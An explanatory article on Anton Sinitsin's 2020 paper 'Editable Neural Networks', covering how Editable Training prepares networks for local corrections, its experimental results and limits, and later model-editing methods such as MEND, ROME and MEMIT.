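# Anton Sinitsin and "Editable Neural Networks," an early method of model editing

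## The problem of correcting one mistake in a trained network

Model editing means changing a trained neural network so that it answers chosen inputs differently while its other behaviour stays the same. Five researchers from the Russian technology company Yandex and the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, including Anton Sinitsin and Plokhotnyuk, presented an early paper on the subject, *Editable Neural Networks*, at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020. They wanted to patch a network's mistake on one input "without influencing the model behavior on other samples". Their method, Editable Training, prepares the network in advance so that a few small adjustments can later fix an error with little other damage.

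"Editable Neural Networks" presents the problem as urgent because people were trusting neural networks with increasingly important decisions, and a single error could lose money, ruin a reputation or kill someone. A misclassified image that would hardly matter in academic research could be fatal for a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car. The paper's second example is a real case from October 2017, when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who worked in a West Bank settlement. He had posted a photo of himself next to a bulldozer with the words "good morning" in Arabic, which Facebook's software translated into Hebrew as "attack them," according to The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates 'Good Morning' As 'Attack Them'*. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, according to *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, a post on the linguistics blog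 Language Log that quotes the newspaper Haaretz.

That last detail makes the arrest as much a failure of police procedure as of translation. Model editing could not have prevented the arrest, because someone has to notice a mistake before correcting it. An edit could only have stopped the software from repeating the mistake, which is why Sinitsin and colleagues emphasize speed so much.

Anton Sinitsin, the first author, is a machine-learning researcher at Yandex. The paper lists Vsevolod Plokhotnyuk and Dmitriy Pyrkin as equal contributors with him; the other two authors are Sergei Popov and Artem Babenko. Sinitsin and Babenko had worked together the year before on nearest-neighbour search, which means finding the item in a large database that is most similar to a query. Fast methods link similar items in a graph and move from each item to the neighbour closest to the query. The search can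 get stuck at an item that is closer to the query than all its neighbours but is not the best match in the database. In *Learning to Route in Similarity Graphs*, Baranchuk, Persiyanov and colleagues, including Sinitsin and Babenko, (2019) trained a network to choose each move using information about the whole graph.

Sinitsin's later papers deal with larger systems. In *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*, Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) designed a way to train one network across volunteers' computers with uneven speeds and unreliable connections. Forty volunteers used it to train a Bengali language model in eight days. In *Hogwild! Inference*, Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025) ran several copies of a language model in parallel on one problem and gave each copy immediate access to the others' working memory. The most recent paper, *Evaluating Memory Structure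 in LLM Agents* (2026), by Shutova, Olenina and colleagues, lists Sinitsin at Yandex as the contact author. It introduces a benchmark that tests whether agents built on language models can organise their long-term notes into structures such as ledgers and family trees. The agents could do so reliably when the prompt specified the structure, but they did not always recognise which one to use without that help. The *Anton Sinitsin* page in the csauthors database lists these five papers for 2019 to 2026. All of them are technical, and Sinitsin has no known public position on AI risk or alignment.

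### Why one correction disturbs other answers

A neural network computes its answers using many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets them through many small changes, each reducing the error on a batch of examples. Sinitsin and colleagues point out that in most architectures, the prediction for a single input depends on all the parameters. A change that corrects one answer can therefore spoil others.

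The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which here means training the network a little further on the one example it got wrong. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) give the example of a language model trained in 2019 that still favours Theresa May over Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom. They explain that fine-tuning on that single question tends to overfit, or fit the exact example too closely, so answers to unrelated questions change while a rephrased version of the same question may still get the old answer. Keeping the change to the parameters small doesn't reliably prevent this, because even a minimal change may produce completely different outputs for many inputs, as De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) note in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*.

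Researchers had long known of a related effect called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns several tasks one after another gets worse at the earlier ones. Some remedies limit changes to the parameters that mattered most for the earlier tasks, and others mix old examples back into the training. Sinitsin and colleagues saw their problem as similar but distinct, because model editing involves no sequence of tasks, only a correction that should leave everything else unchanged.

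One of the two workarounds available to practitioners at the time was to retrain the network from scratch on the original data plus new examples that covered the mistake. Retraining is thorough, but in many practical applications it takes weeks on huge datasets, and in the meantime the faulty network either stays in service or goes offline. Language models are harder still to retrain because, as De Cao and colleagues observe, few organisations can repeat the original training at all.

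The other workaround was a lookup table of problem inputs and their right answers, which replaces the network's output whenever one of those inputs comes up. It takes almost no computation and leaves the parameters alone, but an entry for one photograph doesn't cover a photograph of the same object from another angle, or an entry for one sentence a paraphrase of it. How much this matters depends on the task. Mitchell and colleagues later tried a simple editor that stores corrections in memory, and it performed strongly on question answering and fact-checking but generally failed at text generation.

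### What an editor has to do

Sinitsin and colleagues begin their own solution with a formal statement of the task. Write θ for the network's parameters. An editor is a procedure that takes these parameters and a desired correction and returns new parameters θ′:

θ′ = Edit(θ, *l*)

The symbol *l* stands for the constraint, which expresses the correction as a number. The edit succeeds if *l*(θ′) is zero or less. For a classifier that should assign the input *x* to the class *y*\*, the constraint is

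*l*(θ) = max over all classes *y* of ln *p*(*y* | *x*, θ) − ln *p*(*y*\* | *x*, θ)

For classification, "Editable Neural Networks" measures a mistake by subtracting the log-probability of the correct class from that of the class the network currently ranks highest. The difference is positive while a wrong class ranks highest and zero once the correct class does. Other tasks need only a different formula. For machine translation, the formula compares the log-probability of the desired translation with that of the most likely alternatives.

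A practical editor must meet three requirements. Reliability means that the edited network gives the desired answer on the edited input. Locality means that the edit changes as little as possible elsewhere. For a classifier, "Editable Neural Networks" measures this as the share of inputs in a separate control set whose predicted class changes after the edit. Efficiency means that the editor runs quickly and uses little memory.

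Reliability and locality are each trivial to achieve alone. An editor that returned a network answering "bird" to every picture would be perfectly reliable for any correction to "bird", and one that returned the old parameters would be perfectly local. The difficulty is achieving both, though a lookup table does so efficiently, at least for the exact inputs it lists. Sinitsin and his coauthors object to the lookup table because of a property missing from their list: a correction should carry over to inputs that mean the same or show the same thing. They called this behaviour "highly desirable" and ran one experiment on it with pairs of similar images.

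Mitchell and colleagues made it a separate requirement that a correction also apply to rephrasings of the same question, and called this generality. In their example, an editor that corrects the answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" should also correct the answer to "Who is the UK PM?", but should not change the answer to which team the footballer Lionel Messi plays for. De Cao and colleagues call the same property consistency and use "generality" for the ability to edit a network that has not been prepared for editing, which Editable Training does not offer.

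Generality conflicts with locality, because an edit has to change the model's answers to some inputs but not others. Mitchell and colleagues describe an edit that changed too much. After they corrected a model's answer about the president of Mexico, the model also gave the president's name when asked for the vice president.

### Turning a plane into a bird

The most direct editor for a neural network uses gradient descent, the same procedure that trains it. The gradient of the constraint, written ∇*l*(θ), gives for each parameter the direction and the rate at which a small increase would change the constraint. The editor moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the constraint:

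θ ← θ − α ∇*l*(θ)

The learning rate α sets the length of the step. The editor checks the constraint again after each step and stops when the constraint reaches zero or after a fixed number of steps. An edit can fail because of this limit, so reliability needs to be measured.

In an invented example, a classifier receives a photograph of a bird and gives the probabilities plane 0.60, bird 0.30 and ship 0.10. Plane has the highest probability, so the constraint's value is ln 0.60 − ln 0.30, or about 0.69. The choice of classes is realistic, since Sinitsin and colleagues note that an image labelled "plane" is far more likely to need correcting to "bird" than to "truck" or "ship".

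This kind of classifier computes a score for each class and makes the probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the constraint is the plane score minus the bird score. To keep the arithmetic short, the editor in this example can change only the three biases, which are constants that the network's last layer adds to the scores. The gradient is +1 for the plane bias, −1 for the bird bias and 0 for the ship bias. With a learning rate of 0.2, each step lowers the plane score by 0.2 and raises the bird score by 0.2, so the gap between them shrinks by 0.4.

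| | Plane | Bird | Ship | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| After one step | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| After two steps | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0 |

After the second step, "bird" has the highest probability, so the constraint is zero and the editor stops. The margin is narrow because the constraint only requires "bird" to rank first.

The network adds the same three biases to its scores for every picture, so the edit affects other pictures too. For example, a second photograph might show a real plane, which the network had correctly classified with probabilities of 0.65 for plane, 0.30 for bird and 0.05 for ship. After the edit, the probabilities are about 0.47 for plane and 0.48 for bird, so the network now calls the plane a bird. Any picture labelled "plane" loses that label if plane had been less than about 2.2 times as probable as bird.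 An editor that changes parameters deeper in the network can make the correction depend more on what the picture shows, but those parameters also affect the answers for many other pictures. Editable Training keeps the gradient-descent editor and trains the network so that the editor's steps disturb fewer other answers.

To compare editors, Sinitsin and his coauthors measured this damage with a quantity they called drawdown. For a classifier, it is the absolute difference between the error rates on a test set before and after an edit, averaged over many separate edits. Mitchell and colleagues adapted the measure to language models, where drawdown is either the loss of accuracy or the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text.

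Drawdown is easy to compute, and a large one proves that an edit was not local, but a small one can hide many changed predictions. Suppose that an edit makes 200 right answers wrong in a test set of 10,000 pictures and makes 200 wrong answers right. The error rate stays the same, so the drawdown is zero, although 400 predictions have changed. "Editable Neural Networks" defines locality by the share of predictions that change, which here is 4 per cent. De Cao and colleagues criticised the 2020 experiments for reporting how often edits succeeded and how overall performance changed, but not how many of the original predictions stayed the same. This matters most for a network already in use, whose predictions people may have analysed and tested at length.

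## How Editable Training works and what its tests showed

Editable Training trains a network to be easy to edit while it learns its ordinary task. It repeatedly edits a temporary copy of the network, measures how well the edit worked, and adjusts the original so that later edits work better. Sinitsin and colleagues based the method on meta-learning, which trains a model so that a later, short round of learning works well.

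### One training step

For an image classifier, each training step goes as follows:

1. The procedure takes a batch of training pictures and computes the usual classification loss.
2. It picks one training picture and, at random, a class to assign to it. The picture might show a frog and the class might be "truck".
3. The gradient-descent editor takes up to *k* steps towards the answer "truck" for that picture. The limit was ten in the experiments on small pictures. This produces edited parameters θ′ alongside the original θ.
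4. The procedure scores θ′ on whether the edit worked and on how far it moved the predictions for other pictures.
5. It traces these scores back through the editor's steps to θ, changes θ slightly, and discards θ′.

The target class can be absurd because the network keeps only θ, and the usual loss goes on teaching θ that the picture shows a frog. The full objective has three terms:

Obj(θ) = L_base(θ) + c_edit · L_edit(θ) + c_loc · L_loc(θ)

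L_base is the usual loss. Training needs it because a network that gave every class nearly the same probability would be very easy to edit but useless.

L_edit is max(0, *l*(θ′)), the amount by which the constraint is still violated when the editor stops. It is zero if the edit succeeded, so it penalises failed edits but does not reward finishing in fewer steps. In the tests on small images, the best editor needed slightly more steps on average after Editable Training (4.13) than before (3.11).

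L_loc measures locality. For each of a sample of inputs, it compares the class probabilities under θ with those under θ′, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

L_loc(θ) = average over *x* of D_KL( *p*(*y* | *x*, θ) ‖ *p*(*y* | *x*, θ′) )

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. In the earlier invented example, the side effect on the photograph of a real plane produces a divergence of about 0.07. L_loc also increases when the probabilities shift too little to change the predicted class.

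No term rewards an edit for carrying over to similar inputs. If anything, L_loc discourages it, because it counts every changed prediction as damage.

The weights c_edit and c_loc set the balance between the training objectives. Sinitsin and colleagues found that large values somewhat reduced the network's ordinary accuracy, while small ones had no noticeable effect on it. They attribute this to most networks having more parameters than their task needs, which leaves room for editability.

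Training also uses gradient descent to adjust the editor's step size α and other settings. Large steps finish an edit quickly but can overshoot. With small steps, the editor stops closer to the point where the answer changes, but it may reach its step limit before the edit succeeds. Learning α together with the network's parameters θ lets the network and editor adapt to each other.

### The cost of training through the editor

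Tracing the scores back to θ is the expensive part. The procedure has to work out how a small change in the original parameters would alter a loss computed on the edited ones, with the editor's steps in between. For a single step, θ′ = θ − α∇*l*(θ), the chain rule gives

gradient with respect to θ = (I − α∇²*l*(θ)) ∇L(θ′)

Here L is the loss on the edited parameters and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The matrix ∇²*l*(θ) holds second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient for one parameter changes as another moves, for each pair of parameters. ResNet-18, the image network in most of the tests, has about 12 million parameters, so the full matrix would have some 140 trillion entries if the editor could change them all. Software therefore computes only the matrix's product with the vector on the right, without ever writing out the full matrix.

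Taking several editor steps requires computing several such products in a row, and a standard implementation stores every step's intermediate results until it has worked back through them. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues explain in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) that computation and memory both grow in proportion to the number of steps, which has often restricted researchers to small models and few steps. They reorder the calculation, which cuts memory use more than tenfold and running time by up to a quarter. In 2020, Sinitsin and colleagues saved time by letting the editor change only one part of the network, but training still took about 2.5 times as long as usual.

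### How an edit spreads

A made-up example with a single linear layer shows what the extra training can achieve. The layer multiplies each of a picture's features by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose the picture to correct has the features (1, 1) and the edit must raise its score by 1. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the features, so it adds 0.5 to each weight.

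A second picture with the features (1, 0) uses only one of those weights, and its score unintentionally rises by 0.5. A third picture, with the features (1, −1), gains 0.5 from one weight and loses 0.5 from the other, so its score doesn't change. In general, the unwanted change is the overlap between the two pictures' features, (*h* · *h*′), divided by the edited picture's overlap with itself, (*h* · *h*).

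The editor cannot avoid this side effect if it changes only these weights, but training can change the earlier layers so that they produce features that overlap less between unrelated pictures. Some overlap has to stay, because it also carries a correction over to similar pictures. In deeper networks, too, the effect of learning one example on another depends on how similarly the network represents them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes "orthogonal pairs" of examples, which barely affect each other, and contradictory pairs, where learning one makes the network less confident about the other.

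There is some evidence that training through updates pushes networks this way. Javed and White (2019), in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*, used a similar procedure against catastrophic forgetting, and their networks learned highly sparse features, with few active for any one input. Sparse features overlap less, but *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online* (2024) cautions that two inputs will usually share at least one active feature, so sparsity alone doesn't prevent interference.

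Sinitsin and colleagues looked for such a change indirectly. In an ordinary network, edits did the most damage to pictures of the same class as the edited one. After Editable Training, edits grouped less neatly by the picture's original class. The researchers hypothesized that the network had learned features that let an edit disturb its own class less, but they did not measure the overlap itself.

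### Tests on small pictures

The table gives the main results of the 2020 paper. Each image test used 1,000 separate edits. Drawdown is in percentage points of error, except for translation, where it is in points of BLEU, a score for similarity to human translations.

| Test | Preparation and editor | Error or BLEU before edits | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random target classes | None; plain gradient descent | 6.3% | 3.8 |
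| | None; RMSProp | 6.3% | 1.77 |
| | None; RMSProp with elastic weights | 6.3% | 1.24 |
| | Nearest-neighbour classifier (100 neighbours) | 7.04% | 1.05 |
| | Editable Training; RMSProp | 6.31% | 0.86 |
| | Same, with c_loc ten times larger | 7.19% | 0.65 |
| ImageNet, random target classes | None; existing layers | 30.95% | 3.89 |
| | Editable Training; existing layers | 30.53% | 3.78 |
| | None; added layer | 30.95% | 9.18 |
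| | Distillation only; added layer | 30.75% | 2.80 |
| | Editable Training; added layer | 30.61% | 0.57 |
| Natural adversarial examples, correct target classes | None | 30.99% | 4.54 |
| | Distillation only | 30.75% | 1.62 |
| | Editable Training on random targets | 30.79% | 0.314 |
| | Editable Training on realistic targets | 30.76% | 0.146 |
| German–English translation | None | 34.77 BLEU | 0.76 |
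| | Editable Training, same step size | 34.80 BLEU | 0.35 |
| | Editable Training, smaller step size | 34.81 BLEU | 0.17 |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Each edit started from the same unedited ResNet-18 and assigned a random class to one test picture. In about one edit in ten, this was the class the network already predicted. Since the network was right about 94 per cent of the time, nearly all the other edits replaced a right answer with a wrong one. This is a fair test of whether an editor can force an answer without side effects, but hardly a test of whether it can correct the network's mistakes.

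More than half of the fall in drawdown from 3.8 to 0.86 came without special training, from using a better editor, RMSProp, and letting it change only the third of the network's four main groups of layers. RMSProp divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. The choice of layers matters a great deal, because the same editor had a drawdown of 22.8 when it could change only the first group.

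With the same editor and layers, Editable Training halved drawdown from 1.77 to 0.86. Elastic weight consolidation, which counters catastrophic forgetting by protecting the most important parameters, reduced drawdown to 1.24 without any special training, although about 2 per cent of its edits failed.

The nearest-neighbour baseline classifies a picture by the labels of the training pictures most similar to it, and an edit switches some of those labels. It came close to Editable Training on drawdown only by making more errors before any edit. A user who would accept an error rate of about 7 per cent could get an even lower drawdown, 0.65, from the version of Editable Training with a larger c_loc.

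Sinitsin and colleagues also trained a network that is edited by adding a correction to its internal signals, without changing its parameters. This version was simpler to implement and had a drawdown of 1.06, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from preparing a network for edits, whatever form they take. The paper reports one figure per setting and no spread across repeated training runs, so small differences, such as 0.86 versus 1.06, may be partly due to chance.

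### Preparing a network that already exists

Few people would retrain a large network from scratch just to make it easier to edit, so for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, Sinitsin and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained network with Editable Training. They replaced the usual loss with a penalty for departing from the original network's predictions. Fine-tuning took less than 48 hours on a single graphics card, and each edit then took less than 150 milliseconds.

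Distillation, which trains a network to reproduce another network's predictions, slightly improved accuracy by itself in these tests. The researchers added a control with distillation but no practice edits. That control is the right comparison for the added layer, because the 9.18 for the pre-trained network comes from editing a new layer with random parameters, which nobody would do in practice.

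Distillation alone lowers the figure from 9.18 to 2.80, about three quarters of the total fall. The remaining step, from 2.80 to 0.57, is still almost a fivefold reduction. In DenseNet-169, a deeper network, the same step was much smaller, from 1.67 to 0.96.

Without an added layer, the method hardly helped. For edits to the existing layers, drawdown fell only from 3.89 to 3.78 in ResNet-18 and from 5.20 to 4.47 in DenseNet-169. One possible reason is that the researchers fine-tuned the existing layers with a learning rate a hundred times smaller than that of the added layer. The strong ImageNet results are for a network with a new layer designed for edits, so they don't show that fine-tuning makes any network editable.

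### More realistic corrections

The most convincing image test used natural adversarial examples, which are ordinary photographs that neural networks misclassify unusually often. The pre-trained network classified fewer than 1 per cent of them correctly, but the correct class was usually among its top 100 predictions. Each edit corrected a real error by assigning one photograph its correct class.

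Editable Training with random targets had a drawdown of 0.314, against 1.62 for distillation alone. Sinitsin and colleagues then chose the practice targets to match how highly the network usually ranks the right class when it makes this kind of mistake. That lowered drawdown to 0.146, a net change of about 73 of the 50,000 pictures used to measure it. Training on 6,500 actual adversarial examples gave 0.167, which was no better. Matching the ranks is useful because a developer may have a rough idea of how a network goes wrong without having thousands of examples of its mistakes.

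The paper's only test of whether a correction carries over to similar pictures used the same photographs. For each one, the researchers found the most similar picture in the test set, edited the network on five altered versions of the photograph, and checked five altered versions of the similar picture. The network assigned them the new class 86.7 per cent of the time after training with random targets and 85.9 per cent after training with realistic ones.

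These figures are hard to interpret. The paper gives no rate for a network without Editable Training, so the training's effect on the rate is unknown. It also doesn't report how often the two pictures showed the same kind of object, or how often the network had already given that class to the second picture before the edit. Where the objects differed, giving the second picture the same class would have been a new mistake. The test does show that the edits avoided the weakness of a lookup table, which is that each correction applies to only a single image.

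Sinitsin and colleagues also applied up to 25 edits in a row, repeating the sequence ten times. They concluded that a network trained with Editable Training could handle successive edits, even though its training had involved only single edits. A service that corrects mistakes as users report them would soon need more than 25 edits.

### Translation

The last experiment applied the method to a German–English translation model. During training, an edit had to make the target translation more likely than any of the 32 translations that an ordinary model ranked as most likely. Edits could change only the last layer of the part of the model that generates the English text.

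At the same step size, Editable Training cut the BLEU drawdown from 0.76 to 0.35 with no loss of translation quality. The drawdown fell further, to 0.17, with a smaller step size, but the paper gives no result for an ordinary model at that size. The smaller step might have helped that model too. However, Sinitsin and colleagues report tuning the editor's settings as they had for CIFAR-10, where they looked for the lowest drawdown, so the larger step may already have been the ordinary model's best. Without a comparison at the smaller step size, 0.35 is the safer result to quote.

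The targets were also fairly easy to reach. The researchers sampled them from a translation model trained on the same data, so such a model might have produced any of them anyway. Replacing "attack them" with "good morning" could require a bigger change.

### What the drawdown figures can support

All these results share the weakness that De Cao and colleagues pointed out, since newly wrong and newly corrected answers cancel out in the drawdown. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, show how much this can hide. They trained ResNet-18 twice on ImageNet and got error rates of 30.24 and 30.29 per cent, a difference of 0.05 points when measured as drawdown. But on 6.44 per cent of the pictures, the second network was wrong where the first had been right, so it must have corrected nearly as many of the first network's errors.

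Two separately trained networks differ far more than a network and its edited copy, so the hidden changes after an edit are probably much smaller. But drawdown gives only the minimum share of predictions that changed, with or without Editable Training, and halving that minimum doesn't prove that the actual share halved. Later researchers have counted the broken answers directly. For example, *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports how many facts a language model answered correctly before an update but got wrong afterward.

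L_loc penalises every shift in the predictions, including those that cancel in the total, so a network trained with it that makes fewer net errors after an edit probably changes fewer answers too. The 2020 paper does not report how many answers changed. In its tests with the same editor and the same layers, Editable Training roughly halved the disturbance to overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 and in translation, and reduced it further in ResNet-18's added layer on ImageNet, with almost no loss of ordinary performance.

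## What later editors of language models kept and dropped

Editable Training changes a model before anyone has found a mistake in it. This was practical for image classifiers, but language models were growing to billions of parameters, and the researchers who took up model editing in 2021 wanted to leave the original model unchanged until an edit was needed. Mitchell and colleagues distinguished Editable Training, which later papers abbreviate to ENN, from methods that use an editor network. ENN builds editability into the model's own parameters, while an editor network is a small separate network that computes the parameter change for each edit.

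Built-in editability needs no extra parameters and works with ordinary gradient descent. However, developers have to repeat the training for every new model, and the training may change some of the model's answers even before its first edit. An editor network avoids the second problem, and Mitchell and colleagues suggested that several models could in theory share the computation needed to train one.

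### KnowledgeEditor

In 2021, De Cao and colleagues built KnowledgeEditor, a network that edits language models. Their main objection to Editable Training was that it required computationally intensive special training of the original network, which they considered feasible for a translation model but problematic for a large pre-trained language model. They also found the method too sensitive to its settings, such as the weights in the objective and the choice of layers to edit. The method did not ensure that a correction would also apply to rephrasings of the same question.

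Their last objection was that Editable Training only penalises an edit for disturbing other predictions, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the damage. KnowledgeEditor's training sets a limit instead:

minimise Σ L(θ′; *x̂*, *a*) subject to C(θ, θ′) ≤ *m*

The sum runs over the question and any available rephrasings *x̂*, and L is the loss on the desired answer *a*. C adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the original and edited predictions for other inputs. Whenever the editor network succeeds on more than 90 per cent of its edits, the procedure multiplies the margin *m* by 0.8, which gradually tightens the limit. In practice, the method differs less from a penalty than the formula suggests, because solving the constrained problem exactly is intractable. De Cao and colleagues instead used Lagrangian relaxation, which turns the limit back into a weighted penalty, and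 estimated C from a sample of inputs.

To make an edit, KnowledgeEditor encodes the question, the current answer and the desired answer as a single vector. From this vector, small networks compute how to change each weight matrix *W*:

Δ*W* = gate · (scale ⊙ ∇L + offset)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The scale strengthens or weakens each entry of the gradient, the offset adds a separate change, and the gate, a number between 0 and 1, can switch off the whole change to a matrix. De Cao and colleagues thus kept the gradient used in Editable Training but modified it before applying it to the model. They also tried a version without the gradient, but it learned far too slowly.

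In one example, a later editing method corrected a model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. After the edit, the model answered "Windhoek" to both the original question and an equivalent one, and its answers about other facts stayed the same. The method's changes tended to concentrate in a few components, which were not the ones with the largest gradients. A plain gradient step may therefore change the wrong components most in a network that Editable Training has not prepared for it.

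### MEND

Mitchell and colleagues also started from the gradient in their editor, Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition (MEND), but the gradient's size was an obstacle. A weight matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million entries, and even a simple linear network that turned its gradient into a very restricted kind of update would need two trillion parameters.

MEND gets around this because the gradient of a linear layer has a simple structure. For one token, a word or part of a word, it is the product of a column and a row of numbers:

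∇L = δ *u*ᵀ

Here *u* holds the layer's inputs and δ holds the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. A matrix of this form has rank one, and in this example 20,000 numbers determine all its entries. MEND's editor network takes *u* and δ and returns modified versions, *ũ* and δ̃, which give the new weights:

*W̃* = *W* − α δ̃ *ũ*ᵀ

For a longer text, MEND computes one such product per token and adds them up. It also learns a step size α for each layer. The editor network initially returns its inputs unchanged, so MEND begins as ordinary fine-tuning and improves with training. Without this starting point, its success rate in a text-generation test fell from 0.86 to 0.27.

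The earlier example with a single linear layer shows what modifying *u* can do. Gradient descent corrected the picture with the features (1, 1) by adding 0.5 to each weight, which also raised the score of a second picture, with the features (1, 0), by 0.5. Adding 1 to the second weight alone also corrects the first picture and leaves the second picture's score unchanged, but it lowers the score of a third picture, with the features (1, −1), by 1. The best direction for the edit depends on which inputs are common, and MEND learns it from practice edits. Editable Training keeps the direction that gradient descent gives and changes the features.

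MEND's training otherwise follows that of Editable Training (2020) and keeps the locality loss. It drops the usual task loss because the model itself is not being trained. The edit loss measures the answer to a rephrased question, so MEND, unlike Editable Training, trains directly for generality.

MEND adjusts only the editor network's parameters during training, so it can treat the gradient as a fixed input and avoid the second derivatives that make Editable Training computationally demanding. It also needs no second copy of the original model, which Editable Training uses to keep a pre-trained network's predictions from drifting. Mitchell and colleagues could train MEND for models with more than 10 billion parameters on one graphics card in less than a day.

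### Testing Editable Training again

The same researchers re-implemented Editable Training and compared it with MEND. Edit success in the table is the average accuracy on the edited input and its variants, so it combines reliability and generality. The variants were rephrasings in the first two tasks and shortened passages in text generation.

| Test | Editable Training | MEND |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, 110 million parameters | 0.99 | > 0.99 |
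| Question answering, 139 million parameters | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Text generation on Wikitext, 82 million parameters | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Question answering, 5 edits at once | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Question answering, 25 edits at once | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Question answering, 75 edits at once | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Question answering, 125 edits at once | 0.11 | 0.67 |

For single edits to small models, Editable Training was as good as its successor, MEND. On Wikitext, its edits succeeded more often and raised perplexity less, by 0.094 against 0.225 for MEND. Fine-tuning without any preparation succeeded only 29 per cent of the time on that task.

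Editable Training also could not handle many simultaneous edits, and it needed too much memory for any of the larger models, which started at 2.7 billion parameters. The failure on simultaneous edits is less certain than it appears in the table, because the re-implementation took one gradient step per edit, where the original took up to ten. A correction left incomplete by the first step could not be finished, which probably matters more with 25 corrections than with one. Mitchell and colleagues also simplified the edit loss. They describe the original step size as fixed and report that learning it improved performance, although Sinitsin and colleagues had learned it too.

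The memory problem is more fundamental. Even when an edit changes only the last layer, Editable Training adjusts the rest of the network to make that edit work, so it has to compute gradients for the whole model. However, Mitchell and colleagues used none of the standard memory-saving techniques, and they note that no optimised implementation was available.

### ROME and MEMIT

In 2022, a group centred on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which required no practice edits. In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues first looked for the place where a language model retrieves a fact, then calculated a change to the weights there.

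To locate a fact, they ran the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and recorded its internal signals. They ran it again with random noise added to the name of the subject, which usually makes the answer wrong. Finally, they restored the recorded signals one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, noise reduced the average probability of the correct word from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring one signal at the last token of the subject's name, in a middle layer, raised it to 15.0 per cent. Further tests pointed to the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, which process each token separately.

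ROME treats one weight matrix in such a layer as a memory that returns a value *v* for a key *k*. The key represents the subject, and the value represents what the model recalls about it. Gradient descent finds a new value *v*\* that makes the model state the new fact, with a penalty for changing how the model continues the subject's name followed by "is a". ROME then writes the new pair into the matrix:

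*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which keys commonly occur with which features. The formula stores the new value exactly while changing the values for other keys as little as possible, measured by squared error.

In the single-layer example, suppose nine of ten other pictures have the features (1, 0) and the tenth has (1, −1). The formula adds 0.15 to the first weight and 0.85 to the second. The common pictures gain 0.15 points each instead of 0.5, while the rare one loses 0.69. Over the ten pictures, the total squared disturbance falls from 2.25 under gradient descent to 0.69. MEND has to learn a good direction from practice edits, while ROME calculates one from statistics about the inputs.

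Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts, since a model may already have partly learned a true one. They found that ROME's edits changed answers about similar subjects less than other methods' edits did. GPT-2 XL preferred the right answer for 78.1 per cent of prompts about similar subjects before any edit, 75.4 per cent after ROME's edits, 40.4 per cent after fine-tuning and 37.9 per cent after MEND's edits. When the researchers trained MEND on the same kind of false facts, it did better on rephrasings but fell to 5.5 per cent on similar subjects. The locality losses of MEND and Editable Training both use randomly chosen inputs, which Mitchell and colleagues had already warned are too easy to prevent confusion between related questions.

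ROME inserts one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the calculation to thousands of facts and spread the changes over several layers. Its editor, MEMIT, stored 10,000 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The edited model answered 96.7 per cent of the edited questions correctly and 89.7 per cent of the rephrased ones. On the edited questions, plain fine-tuning reached 69.6 per cent, ROME 21.0 and MEND 19.4.

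"Editable Neural Networks" had little direct influence on ROME and MEMIT. The ROME paper does not cite it, and the MEMIT paper describes it in one sentence before distinguishing its own method from meta-learning. ROME's formula comes from earlier work by Bau and colleagues on image generators and from the 1970s theory of associative memories. Both editors address the same problem as Editable Training and also measure an edit's success separately from its side effects. The 2020 method more directly influenced KnowledgeEditor and MEND, whose developers criticised it in detail and kept parts of it.

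### Newer editor networks

By 2026, some surveys of the field no longer included built-in editability. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites Sinitsin and colleagues for the idea of knowledge editing, but none of its four groups of methods covers training a model in advance so that gradient descent can edit it. The groups are locating and editing a fact, training an editor network, adding parameters, and storing knowledge outside the model.

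Researchers are still developing editor networks. One weakness of these networks is that each learns to edit one fixed model, but every edit changes that model. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports that they therefore struggle with more than about 100 successive edits. Its solution, RLEdit, uses reinforcement learning to train the editor network on whole sequences of edits. According to *UltraEdit* (2025), the reward favours learning the new fact, preserving unrelated answers, retaining earlier edits and keeping the changes small. Editable Training may have a similar weakness beyond the 25 successive edits it was tested on, since its practice edits also start from an unedited network.

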